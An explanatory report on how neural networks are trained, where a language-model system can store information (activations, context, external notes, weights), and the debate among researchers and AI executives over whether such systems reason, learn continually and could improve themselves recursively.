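# Can neural networks combine reasoning and persistent memory, and what would that mean for self-improvement?

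## How a neural network is trained and where it can store what it learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it by adjusting the weights on examples until its outputs are close to the ones they want, and then they usually stop. Large language models, the systems behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, are neural networks trained this way. They take in text and continue it.

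Researchers disagree about what this procedure can yield. Some argue that it produces only a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, so a trained network doesn't reason or remember and can't improve itself at anything like a human pace. Others reply that trained networks already reason, and that memory can come from the text they are given, from files stored outside the network, or from new ways of training. Much of the disagreement depends on mechanics simple enough to work through by hand, and on where such a system can store information and for how long.

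### One training step

A neural network is a function y = f(x; θ), where x is the input, y is the output and θ (theta) is the set of all the weights. Training needs a second function, the loss, which expresses the gap between the actual output and the desired one as a single number. Gradient descent, the standard method, computes how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss, then moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it.

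The smallest possible network multiplies its input by a single weight, w. Suppose w = 2, the input is 3 and the target is 9. The prediction is 6 and the squared error is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient, which is the slope of the error with respect to w, is 2 × (6 − 9) × 3 = −18. It is negative, so the error falls as w rises. With a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 2 − 0.01 × (−18) = 2.18, the prediction becomes 6.54 and the squared error drops to about 6.05. Each further step on the same example closes 18% of the remaining gap, so after twenty steps the prediction is about 8.94.

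Training has changed the weight from 2 to 2.18, and the network keeps no copy of the example. Because the same weight is used for every input, the prediction for an input of 5 has also changed, from 10 to 10.9, though no example contained a 5. Sharing weights across inputs lets a network generalise, but it can also cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when the same weights are trained on something new.

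A language model learns by the same kind of step, with billions of weights and a different loss. Its text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the full formula for the loss. At each position in the training text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which typically has 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. These losses are summed over a corpus of one to twenty trillion tokens. Later rounds of training use other targets, such as answers that human raters prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model trains on its own attempts, scored by an automatic check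 such as a unit test.

After that, the developer freezes the weights and puts the model into use. Telling a frozen model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights, as *Teaching AI to learn*, from the outlet Transformer, points out. A conversation can still affect the weights later if the developer trains on it. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. But that requires another training run, at a time the company chooses.

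### How a frozen model produces text

Most current language models are transformers. In each forward pass, a transformer runs its context, the text available to it at that moment, through all its layers and computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it to the context for the next pass. The function f therefore stays fixed while its input grows, and a rising share of that input is the model's own output.

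Earlier tokens affect the new one through a mechanism called attention. Each attention layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. For the newest token, it also computes a query. The layer compares the query with all the keys, turns the match scores into proportions that sum to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. The keys and values of past tokens do not change when new text arrives, so the software stores them in a key-value cache, and each new pass computes only the entries for the latest token.

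A recurrent network, the older design, instead carries forward a hidden state of fixed size and updates it at each token. This state is therefore a compressed summary of the past, whereas a transformer keeps separate entries for every token in its context. Some current models combine the two designs. For example, Qwen3.6-27B, an open model described in *Minima-KV* (2026), has one full attention layer after every three recurrent layers.

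### Four places where information can sit

Most practical systems surround the model with a harness, software that carries out the model's actions, manages its files and fills its context. With the harness included, a system can store information in four places.

| Place | How long it lasts | How much it holds | What writes to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations (values computed inside the network) | One forward pass | Thousands of numbers per token at each layer | The forward pass |
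| Context | One session, or until the harness cuts or summarises it | Up to about a million tokens in current products | The user, tools, the harness and the model's own output |
| Notes (files outside the model) | Until a person or program deletes them | As much as the storage allows | The model by way of the harness, the user, or background software |
| Weights | Until the next training run | Roughly 1 to 4 bits per weight, by current estimates | Training |

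Most activations disappear when the pass ends, but the keys and values last exactly as long as the text they came from, so it is simplest to count them as part of the context.

Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* gives a limit of one million tokens for most of the company's current models. The same page equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million would be about 2,500. When a conversation nears the limit, the software summarises earlier messages to make room. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall get worse as it fills.

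The internal values take up far more room than the words. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) does the sum for Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion weights. It has 80 layers with 8 sets of keys and values each, every key or value has 128 numbers, and every number takes two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token.

The first 2 is there because each token needs both a key and a value. At a million tokens, the cache would take up 328 gigabytes, compared with 140 for the weights. The two would be the same size at around 430,000 tokens. The text itself would take up a few megabytes, so nearly all of the cache is data the network computed from the text and could compute again.

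Systems normally discard caches when a session ends, but could in principle keep them. *KV-LTM* (2026) proposes saving them as long-term memory for personal assistants. Based on its figures, a year of sessions on a model with 8 billion weights would take up more than a terabyte, which partly explains why products store text instead.

A model can store what it learns in notes kept outside the network. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a system in which the model issues commands to view, create or edit files, and the developer's application carries them out. The files are still there when the next conversation begins. Anthropic advises developers to cap file sizes and to delete files that have gone unread for a long time. Its programming tool, Claude Code, works similarly. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session begins with a fresh context, and knowledge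 carries over in instruction files written by the user and notes written by the model. However many notes are stored, only those loaded back into the context can affect an answer.

Estimates of how much a network can store in its weights depend on how capacity is measured. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contain no pattern to generalise from, so the models could only memorise them. Memorisation levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits per weight, based on invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 from a test with random labels. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained had 1.5 billion weights. If their figure held for a model with 70 billion, its capacity would be around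 31 gigabytes, far too little to store trillions of tokens word for word.

The literature uses conflicting names for these stores. *Learning to Remember* (2026) includes key-value caches in "parametric memory", together with weights. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses the term for weights alone and contrasts them with the caches. In *Memory for Large Language Models*, Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a recurrent network's state long-term because it can span a very long sequence, but that doesn't mean it persists after the session ends. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that context and external stores overlap in practice. This overlap is unavoidable because a note becomes context when the harness loads it.

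### One message in all four

Suppose a user tells a model that Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday at ten. During the forward pass over that sentence, which takes a fraction of a second, the activations at "Friday" come to reflect the words before it, including "meeting".

The sentence and its cached keys and values stay in the context. If the user asks when the meeting is, even twenty messages later, the model can use attention to find the relevant entries and answer correctly. In a new conversation with no notes, the model has no information about the meeting.

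A model with a notes system may also write a line to a file, such as "team meeting: Friday 10:00", which the harness loads next time. OpenAI tells users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. The line also doesn't update when the facts change, so a week later the file still lists a meeting that is over. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes this fault in ChatGPT's original saved memories, giving the example of a user who has come home from Singapore but still gets restaurant tips for Singapore. To fix this, OpenAI uses a background process that reviews past chats and rewrites the notes, changing a planned trip to a past one once the date has gone by.

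The message does not change the weights. If the developer later included the conversation in a training run, gradient descent would adjust the weights slightly to better predict that sentence, along with trillions of other tokens. By then nobody would need the meeting time, and it is doubtful that anyone could retrieve it from the weights.

### The update formula and four definitions

One formula covers all of these cases. It comes from a benchmark paper, *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), and without its time indices it reads

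(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e).

Here θ is the weights, s is whatever the system retains outside the weights, and e is experience (examples, records of actions, or feedback). U is the update procedure, and primes mark the values after the update. In the worked step above, θ was 2, e was the pair (3, 9), U was gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, and θ′ was 2.18. If the model is frozen, θ′ = θ and everything it learns has to be stored in s, as when it writes down the meeting time. Some designs change both θ and s. Small memory modules that keep training while the main network stays frozen could count as part of either, and *Continual Learning Exam* counts them as part of s when they are outside the main model.

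In this report, *reasoning* means computing intermediate results and using them to reach an answer. A system that works out 17 × 24 by computing 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and adding them is reasoning, while a system that retrieves a stored answer of 408 is recalling it. The intermediate results can be in written text or in the network's activations, and the steps need not resemble a person's or involve awareness. Some critics of language models mean more than this by "reasoning", so part of their disagreement with other researchers is about what the word means.

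*Persistent memory* is information from one episode that changes what the system does in later episodes, wherever that information is stored. A frozen model on its own has no persistent memory of anything that happened after training, but a system that combines the model with a harness and a folder of notes does.

*Self-improvement* is a lasting gain in a system's abilities that comes from its own activity. The note about the meeting hardly qualifies, because it supplies a fact without making the system better at any task. A note recording that a certain tool fails on large files, and how to work around the problem, would qualify if it improved the system's later work.

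*Recursive self-improvement* is self-improvement that also makes the next improvement easier or faster to obtain. In the formula, this means changing U. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise holds that accumulating knowledge under a fixed learning procedure, even indefinitely, does not by itself make the process recursive. In the one-weight network, moving w from 2 to 2.18 is learning, while raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 changes the learning procedure. A single step then closes 90% of the gap, which would take twelve steps at the original size. At a step size of 0.12, each step overshoots the target by more than the last, and the error grows without limit. A system that altered its own U would need some way to tell a helpful change, such as raising the step size to 0.05, from a harmful one, such as raising it to 0.12.

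## The case that training yields only an input-output mapping

The sceptical view starts from the training procedure described above. As an argument it has four premises.

1. Training scores only a network's outputs, so nothing selects for reasoning as such.
2. After training, the model retains nothing that happens to it.
3. Each forward pass does a fixed amount of computation, however hard the question.
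4. People choose the data, the rewards and the training procedure.

The conclusion is that such a system gets better only when people retrain it.

No single critic defends this whole argument in these words. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, supply some of the premises, but their objection is to a frozen network on its own. Both have proposed machines that would learn for themselves and include neural networks as components.

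### Training as curve fitting

Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained network as a big curve fitted to a large dataset. This is usually called function approximation. Some unknown function links inputs to outputs, the training examples are points on it, and training adjusts the weights to bring the network's curve close to those points.

A simple example shows what worries him. Many networks are built from units whose output is a straight line with one bend, and a sum of such units forms a chain of straight segments. Suppose a network trains on the squares of numbers between 0 and 4 and ends up with a chain that is exact at the whole numbers. It gives 6.5 for the square of 2.5, close to the true 6.25. It had no examples beyond 4, so the last segment continues, rising by 7 for each step of 1. As a result, the network gives 58 for the square of 10 instead of 100.

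Chollet argues that curve fitting can produce only local generalisation, which means success on inputs close to the training examples. He says a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums will get most new sums right but keep making occasional mistakes, because it interpolates between sums it has seen and never learns the exact procedure that children learn at school.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a related point in *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), using a network that learns to copy binary numbers. If all its training examples are even, the last digit is always 0. Any weight attached to that digit is always multiplied by zero, so its gradient is zero and it keeps its starting value. The network therefore learns nothing about how to copy a final 1, though a person who had seen the same examples would probably copy it correctly. Transformers can avoid this problem because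 they apply the same weights at every position, but Marcus's broader worry, that networks fit examples without learning the rule behind them, doesn't depend on it.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects in Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton* that language models learn to mimic what a person would say in a situation, when an intelligent agent needs to learn what will happen if it acts. He adds that a model in conversation has no ground truth to learn from, since nothing defines the right thing to say. Patel replies that models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics do seem to have a goal, and that one had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepts that a system can have the goal of finding a proof, but he regards mathematics as closer to planning with known rules, and says a system has to learn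 the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. His objection therefore applies mainly to training by imitation, and less to training with verifiable rewards.

*Deep Manifold Part 2* (2025) is blunter, calling reasoning and memory in neural networks "illusions of built-in intelligence", although it allows that a network can learn to approximate patterns of reasoning if the data are plentiful and structured enough. In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the common claim that these systems are black boxes. They argue that scientists know the networks' structure, because people designed and built them, and also know the function they are supposed to approximate, which maps inputs to target outputs. The paper is about what it means to understand a network, so it can't be counted as a defense of the whole argument. Still,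 much of the appeal of saying "it only maps inputs to outputs" comes from the thought that there is nothing more to find.

### Frozen weights and human trainers

The premise that models retain nothing has strong support among people who work on learning. In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) write that AI models, once in use, learn "essentially *nothing*". They think this explains some of the trouble such systems have in practice. Real life changes and keeps producing cases missing from the training data, so a bigger training set can't cover everything in advance. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton makes the same complaint about language models and says it is odd to expect expertise from something that no longer learns.

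LeCun has often said in talks and interviews that a language model uses as much computation on a token in a trivial answer as on a token in a very hard one. Strictly, the number of layers is fixed, while the total work grows with the length of the text, because a longer context has more keys to compare. It doesn't grow with the difficulty of the question. Chollet makes a similar point when he calls a deep learning model a static chain of simple transformations, which suits recognising patterns but is poorly suited to procedures with discrete steps, such as carrying a digit.

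Dupoux and colleagues point out that learning from observation can't start without a source of data and a rule that turns each raw item into an input and a target. For text, the rule might be to hide the next token and train the model to predict it. Providing the data and the rule typically takes considerable human expertise, and the researchers conclude that learning in current AI is outsourced to human experts.

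In the Sequoia Capital podcast, Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, asks who would generate synthetic data, the artificial examples on which AI companies now train their models, if all the engineers at OpenAI, Anthropic and similar companies went on vacation. A program can produce unlimited amounts of it, but people have to judge which data would help a model and which would harm it. His example is a drone that has to fly by echolocation, like a bat. Someone would first need to know enough about echolocation to produce the right data, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights would not need an expert. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually, so they have a commercial interest in this diagnosis. Nobody disputes that the weights are frozen, but their judgement of how much this matters deserves more caution.

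An older claim reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. In the 2000s, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who wrote about recursive self-improvement imagined a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and rewrite its own source code. They expected self-improvement to be harder for neural networks and for large hand-coded projects such as Cyc, a collection of common-sense facts. A programmer can read a sorting routine, notice that it is slow and replace it, but a neural network's billions of weights contain no labelled routine to replace.

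### Every program computes a mapping

A deterministic program that takes an input, runs and returns an output computes a mapping, because it pairs each input with one output. This is as true of a chess engine or a proof checker as it is of a phone book. Language models also draw tokens at random, but they still compute a mapping if the random numbers count as part of the input. So the fact that a network is a mapping can't show that it doesn't reason. The same argument would show that no program reasons, whatever the program did between input and output.

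A program that looks up products of two-digit numbers, such as 17 × 24, and a program that works them out have the same input-output mapping, though only the second reasons in this report's sense. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle questions like whether a model reasons by describing it as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. These descriptions are accurate, but the dispute is about the mechanism that produces the outputs. To find it, researchers have to alter parts of the model one at a time and see how each contributes to the behaviour.

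This is also the weak point in Guest and colleagues' case, at least if it is meant to rule out reasoning. Engineers know the arithmetic in every layer and the target, but they don't write the procedure that leads from one to the other. It forms during training, which is why *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes networks as grown rather than built, and says that researchers typically don't know how their models perform a given task. Someone could print out every weight of a network that multiplies correctly and still not know whether it stores the products or calculates them. But not knowing the procedure isn't evidence that the procedure is reasoning.

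A stronger version of the premise about outputs still holds. Two networks with identical outputs on the training data get identical losses, so the loss can't favour one that reasons over one that recalls. But this only matters if recall is a practical way to get a low loss. A table of the products of two-digit numbers needs only 8,100 entries. For ten-digit numbers it needs about 8 × 10¹⁹, which would take up roughly 80 billion gigabytes at one byte each. The previous section estimated that a model with 70 billion weights can store 31 gigabytes. If such a model reliably multiplied random ten-digit numbers in a single pass, it would have to be calculating, even though it was never scored on its method.

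Natural selection doesn't score reasoning either. It acts on survival and reproduction, yet it produced people who reason. In Chollet's account, early brains stored fixed behaviours, and intelligence evolved once animals met situations too varied to prepare for in advance. He thinks ordinary training lacks this pressure, because a fixed task can always be solved by a shortcut. That is a reasonable suspicion about a fixed task, but a corpus of trillions of tokens contains a huge number of different tasks, and a network with limited capacity can't learn a separate shortcut for each. The corpus also contains proofs and worked solutions, whose intermediate steps are tokens the model has to predict, so training does score the steps when someone has written them down.

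The premise reduces to the question of when training a particular network on a particular task produces a calculation and when it produces a lookup table or a shortcut. A general description of training cannot answer this, but evidence from inside networks bears directly on it.

### A rule without memory that can count

The premises about memory and fixed computation are true of a single forward pass, but systems rarely use a pass in isolation. A very small machine is enough to show what difference that makes. It has a tape divided into squares, and a rule that reads one square at a time:

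| Symbol read | Symbol written | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Move one square left |
| 0 or blank | 1 | Stop |

Each count starts at the right-hand end of the tape, and a loop applies the rule until it reaches "stop". On a blank tape, the first count leaves 1. On the second, the rule reads the 1, writes 0, moves left, finds a blank, writes 1 and stops. The tape now reads 10, which is two in binary. The third count leaves 11 and the fourth leaves 100.

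The rule itself has no memory. It responds to a 1 in the same way on the thousandth count as on the first. But the machine as a whole gives a different result each time it receives the same request, depending on what happened before. By the definition in the previous section, the machine has persistent memory. That memory is on the tape, and wiping the tape restarts the count from one.

The total work also varies, although each application of the rule takes the same small amount. Counting from 3 to 4 takes three applications, and counting from 1,023 to 1,024 takes eleven. A limit on one application therefore doesn't limit the machine, as long as the loop keeps running and the tape is long enough.

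A language model with a harness has the same parts. The frozen network serves as the rule, the context and notes serve as the tape, and software runs the loop. It differs in practice because the context is finite and the network must have learned what is worth writing down and how to use it later. But the fact that the mapping is frozen doesn't imply that the system can't remember or do more work on harder problems.

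Chollet comes close to saying this himself. He describes recurrent networks as transformations applied repeatedly inside a "for loop", says this makes them slightly less limited than networks without a loop, and imagines future networks that could also use branches, variables and disk storage. His reading of the ARC-AGI results supports the same point. Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4.5 in 2025, language models grew about 50,000-fold, but their scores on the 2019 version of the test rose only from 0% to around 10%. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which does a great deal of computation while answering, scored 76% at about $200 per task, and 88% at over $20,000. Chollet accepted this as a sign of genuine fluid intelligence, though an expensive one. OpenAI had also trained o3 differently from the earlier models, so the jump doesn't isolate the effect of the extra computation. Scores are now near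 the maximum, and the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) gives that model a verified 97.5% on the same version.

Patel put a form of the reply about loops to Sutton, pointing out that a model can write down an approach to a maths problem, identify it as wrong and start again. Sutton answered that the model will not change in response to what happens, which is true of its weights but not of its context. Javed concedes in the later podcast that more context changes the model's state, but he thinks the weights need to change as well. He compares the case to people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. He takes this as evidence that a mind has to be able to revise what is most deeply ingrained in it, which in a language model would mean the weights.

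The counting machine doesn't settle that disagreement, because it never gets better at counting. To improve, it would need a tape that holds instructions as well as data. Ordinary computers work this way. The Python interpreter is a fixed program, but what a computer can do with it depends on the files it reads, and a Python program can write new files. Similarly, a frozen network that follows written instructions could gain abilities it didn't have at the start, including a better method for writing its own instructions. In the formula (θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e), s would then store part of the update procedure U, so the system could change that part while θ stayed the same. This shows only that such improvement is possible, since a network that misreads its notes or fills them with bad instructions would gain nothing.

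### From the premises to the conclusion

Two of the argument's premises hardly bear on its conclusion, which is about improvement. A system could reason perfectly and still not improve if it retained nothing, and natural selection improves organisms without reasoning. Whether neural networks can reason therefore doesn't settle whether people must do the retraining.

The argument depends mainly on its claims about retention and human control. The premise about retention is true of the *model*, but the conclusion is about the *system*, including its notes. To reach that conclusion, a sceptic must also assume that the important kinds of learning can't be stored outside the weights. Sutton believes something like this. He points to all the new concepts that form in the weights during training and says this process should continue rather than happen only once. He may well be right, but this is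 a claim about what notes can do, and experiments can test it.

Humans do control most current training, but there are exceptions. Javed names two models whose weights Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, updates based on how people use them. He counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, since it pools data from thousands of users and can't teach one person's copy something specific. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is a more striking exception. Its engineers supplied the rules of each game and the training algorithm. The system then generated its own games and trained on them without their help, and it became stronger than any human player. Sutton says the result made him feel vindicated, but he also notes that the rules of games are known, while an agent in the world would have to learn how the world works. It is therefore unclear how far an automatic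 loop can go where no one can write down the rules or a reliable score.

The sceptic also can't just show that somebody else designed the learning procedure, since evolution designed the one people use. Dupoux and colleagues propose to imitate evolution with an outer optimisation process that sets up a learner, which then learns from its own experience. What matters is how much the learner can do once it is set up.

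The old objection about seed AI assumes that a system must understand its own weights to improve itself, but this has turned out to be unnecessary. Developers can't read their models' weights like source code, yet they have improved those models enormously by changing the data, the training code and the software around the network. A capable model could work on all of these too. But a change to how a large network is trained may need a whole training run before anyone knows whether it helped, whereas a program that rewrites a sorting routine can test the new version in seconds.

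## Three opposing views on what is missing

The people in this section mostly accept that language models reason, at least when the models can write out their steps. They disagree about what is still missing. Some think nothing basic is missing, and that more training, longer contexts and better notes will be enough. Others think a system needs a lasting way to learn from experience, in its weights or in a trained memory. Still others think no single model has to learn on the job, because models can help build better successors. The camps overlap, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued for both the first and third views.

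### Nothing basic is missing

In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, released on 30 July 2025 and transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said that continual learning, the ability to keep gaining knowledge and skill from a stream of experience, might prove "not as difficult as it seems". He argued from precedent, saying that reasoning had also looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier but had needed only reinforcement learning and room for the model to write things down. The publication Transformer later quoted him as having "some evidence" for his view of continual learning, but in the transcript he says "maybe some evidence" and doesn't describe it.

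Amodei's use of this precedent rests on a theory he says he has held since 2017. In Patel's *We are near the end of the exponential*, an interview from February 2026, he argues that new methods matter much less than a few ingredients, chiefly computing power, large amounts of varied data, long training and an objective that keeps working at any scale. His example is the step between two early OpenAI models, GPT-1 and GPT-2. GPT-1 learned from a narrow set of literary texts and did poorly on other kinds of writing. After GPT-2 was trained on a broad sample of the web, models began to continue patterns they had never seen. Given a list of house sizes and prices, for example, a model would carry out a rough linear regression. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, starting with maths contests and code, until the skills carry over to tasks the models weren't trained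 on.

For memory, he relies on context, which lets a model take in information as it reads without changing its weights. In the 2025 interview he said nothing prevented a context of 100 million words, about what a person hears in a lifetime, except the work of running it. At the rate given earlier for Llama-3-70B, 100 million words, or some 133 million tokens, would need about 44 terabytes of cached keys and values, more than 300 times the size of the model's weights. Designs that store less per token would need less memory.

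How much experience fits in a context also depends on how it is recorded. Amodei equates a million tokens with days of human learning, since a person would need days or weeks to read a million words. But Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that a million tokens cover at most half an hour of computer work if an agent records it as screenshots. Eight months would take ten billion tokens. If text and audio were enough, 40 million tokens might hold several months of work.

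Programming suits this approach because much of the work is already text. Amodei said users of Claude Code rarely complain that the model hasn't spent a year at their company. It can read the codebase into its context, while a new employee might need six months to learn it. Patel objected that a codebase is a ready-made external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei thought the example supported his own position, since everything the model needed had come from the context. Both points can be right, and it is still unclear how much of an ordinary job people have written down or could write down.

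Amodei admits that sample efficiency, how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, is a puzzle. Models train on trillions of tokens, while no person sees that many words. His tentative explanation is that a network starts from random weights, while evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain. He therefore places training somewhere between evolution and individual learning, and in-context learning somewhere between a person's long-term and short-term learning. If he is right, much of the enormous amount of training a model needs goes toward learning what people inherit.

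As a fallback, he told Kantrowitz that ten million scientists of Nobel Prize standard would still make many breakthroughs in biology even if they could never absorb anything new. If they literally absorbed nothing, though, they couldn't build on one another's discoveries. They would need at least a context in which to read about them, so the argument works better for economic impact than for self-improvement. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, makes the bolder claim that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning "for free".

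Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, made the boldest forecast. According to Transformer, he predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026, a phrase that specifies no test. Amodei was more cautious in February 2026. He saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two, but thought that training plus in-context learning "may just be enough" without it to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, a large population of AI systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel laureates. Patel asked when an AI video editor with six months in the job would match a human editor with the same experience. Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds, and was at least 95% confident that it would happen within ten. In another interview that month, he doubted that continual learning was necessary and suggested that leaving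 it out might be one way to keep AI systems safe.

### Reasoning is there, but lasting learning is not

Patel (2025) accepts the claim about reasoning. In a June essay, he describes reading the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 and seeing the models break problems down and abandon unproductive approaches. "It's actually reasoning!" he writes. But after spending more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast, he rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts, picking clips and helping write essays. His complaint is that a human editor who started at that level would improve, while he found no way to give the models feedback that lasted.

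The models did improve within a session. When Patel wrote essays with a model, its first few paragraphs were bad, so he rewrote them and showed it the results. After about four paragraphs its suggestions became good, but each new session started from the beginning.

Patel doubts that notes are an adequate remedy, and he explains why with a story about saxophone lessons. A student tries to play, and at her first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has to play from those alone. Nobody learns to play, however much the teacher refines the instructions. Patel also reports that Claude Code would sometimes undo an optimisation he and the model had worked out together, because its summary of the session had left out the reason for it. This failure is less serious because a better summary would have prevented it, whereas no summary can replace practice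 on a saxophone. Patel's case therefore depends on how much office work resembles playing an instrument. He suspects a good deal of it does, including the sense his editors have developed of what his audience likes.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, added an argument based on AI companies paying for practice environments that train models to use web browsers or build financial models in Excel. He reasons that this would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job, as people do without rehearsing every program they might one day use. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks this missed the point because it would not be worthwhile to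 build one training pipeline for the way her laboratory prepares slides, then another for the next small task.

Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, says it builds such environments to give the model enough variety to generalise, as happened with text, and not to cover every skill. Patel concedes that it makes sense to teach common tools once, during training, instead of separately for each customer. A company could therefore have good reasons to buy practice environments whether or not it expected models to learn on the job, so the purchases are weak evidence of what it expects. The macrophage example is harder to answer, because nobody would have included that laboratory's slides in the training data.

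Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person. In December he expected companies to release something called continual learning during 2026. He thought it would be real progress, but that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. He compares this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers are still improving. A system released in 2026 could therefore satisfy Douglas and still fall well short of the human-level learning Patel describes.

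Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel that continual learning is important, according to Transformer. But in an interview with Patel in November 2025, he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. If he is right, adding storage won't be enough. A video editor who remembered every cut a client rejected would still have poor judgement if they never worked out what the rejected cuts had in common.

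Several new companies are trying to put lasting learning into the weights. Jessy Lin of Engram says in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that raw intelligence is no longer the main bottleneck and that models need to understand new and changing situations. She wants to build that understanding into the weights as deeply as ordinary training does. Richard Sutton takes a stronger position in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a podcast with Khurram Javed. He estimates that language models account for about a quarter of intelligence and calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Both Lin and Sutton have companies that depend on their views being right.

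### A design that uses context and weights together

After a seminar in October 2025, two dozen researchers set out a middle position in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* (Dorovatas, Schwerin et al., 2026). They argue against relying on long contexts with a frozen model, because long contexts take a lot of compute, models reason less well as the context grows, and a frozen model can't adapt when the world changes fundamentally. They also argue against constantly updating the weights, which takes a lot of compute, needs careful tuning each time and leads to forgetting.

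They propose a system with three parts. A core model does the reasoning. A working memory, much like today's context, holds whatever the current task needs. A long-term memory outlasts the session and can contain text, cached internal values or a small trained network. While working, the system retrieves old experiences and records new ones. Occasionally, when it has gathered enough experience and is idle, it replays its memories, trains the core model on the useful ones and clears the long-term memory. They compare this to the brain, where the hippocampus stores episodes quickly and the cortex learns slowly.

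Suppose a programming agent finds that a tool fails on large files. It can record this at once and use it the next day. After months of similar entries, a round of training might give the core model the general habit of checking a file's size before choosing a tool. The system could then delete the individual entries.

Long-term memory stored as text is easy to add, delete or pass to another model, but it does little to help a system generalise. A small trained network is more compact and generalises better, but it is prone to catastrophic forgetting. Dorovatas and colleagues point out that keeping the network separate from the core model only moves the forgetting to another part of the system.

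Rare updates to the core model should reduce forgetting, though the researchers don't claim to have eliminated it. They also leave open how the system would decide what to keep, what to discard and what to train on. Designers could write rules for this, or the system could learn them. Training on a mistake would be worse than saving it in a note, because nobody can simply delete it from the weights.

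### Models can build their successors

A company doesn't need any of its models to learn on the job if it can keep replacing them. Each model stays frozen while it helps write training code, run experiments and prepare data for the next one. In the formula from the first section, the new training run produces θ′, and better training code changes U, the update procedure. The improvement can therefore be recursive even though no single model changes. The learner is the company together with its models. A new model can also read the notes in its predecessor's files.

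Amodei made this argument in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he writes that the loop is speeding up each month and may be only one or two years from the point where one generation of AI builds the next on its own. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, from September 2026, he wrote that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) extrapolates from the growing length of the tasks that models can complete. If the trend holds, AI systems could in 2027 complete tasks that take a person weeks.

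Amodei told Patel that he expects the speed-up from AI to build on itself gradually rather than jump suddenly, because the work that models can't do limits it. If models did nine tenths of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, the project would still take a tenth of the original time. Patel asked why the leading companies then keep overtaking one another, instead of the one with the best coding model pulling steadily ahead. Amodei replied that until recently the speed-up had been too small to matter.

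In a comment on Patel's June essay, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress, disagreed about timing. He gave even odds of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date. He attributed the difference to one assumption, that research on algorithms will speed up once AI systems surpass the best human programmers, which he expected in early 2028. Ideas that seem due in 2032 would then arrive in 2028. *AI 2027* describes a crude version before then, in which developers fine-tune a model on new data from its work every week and eventually every day.

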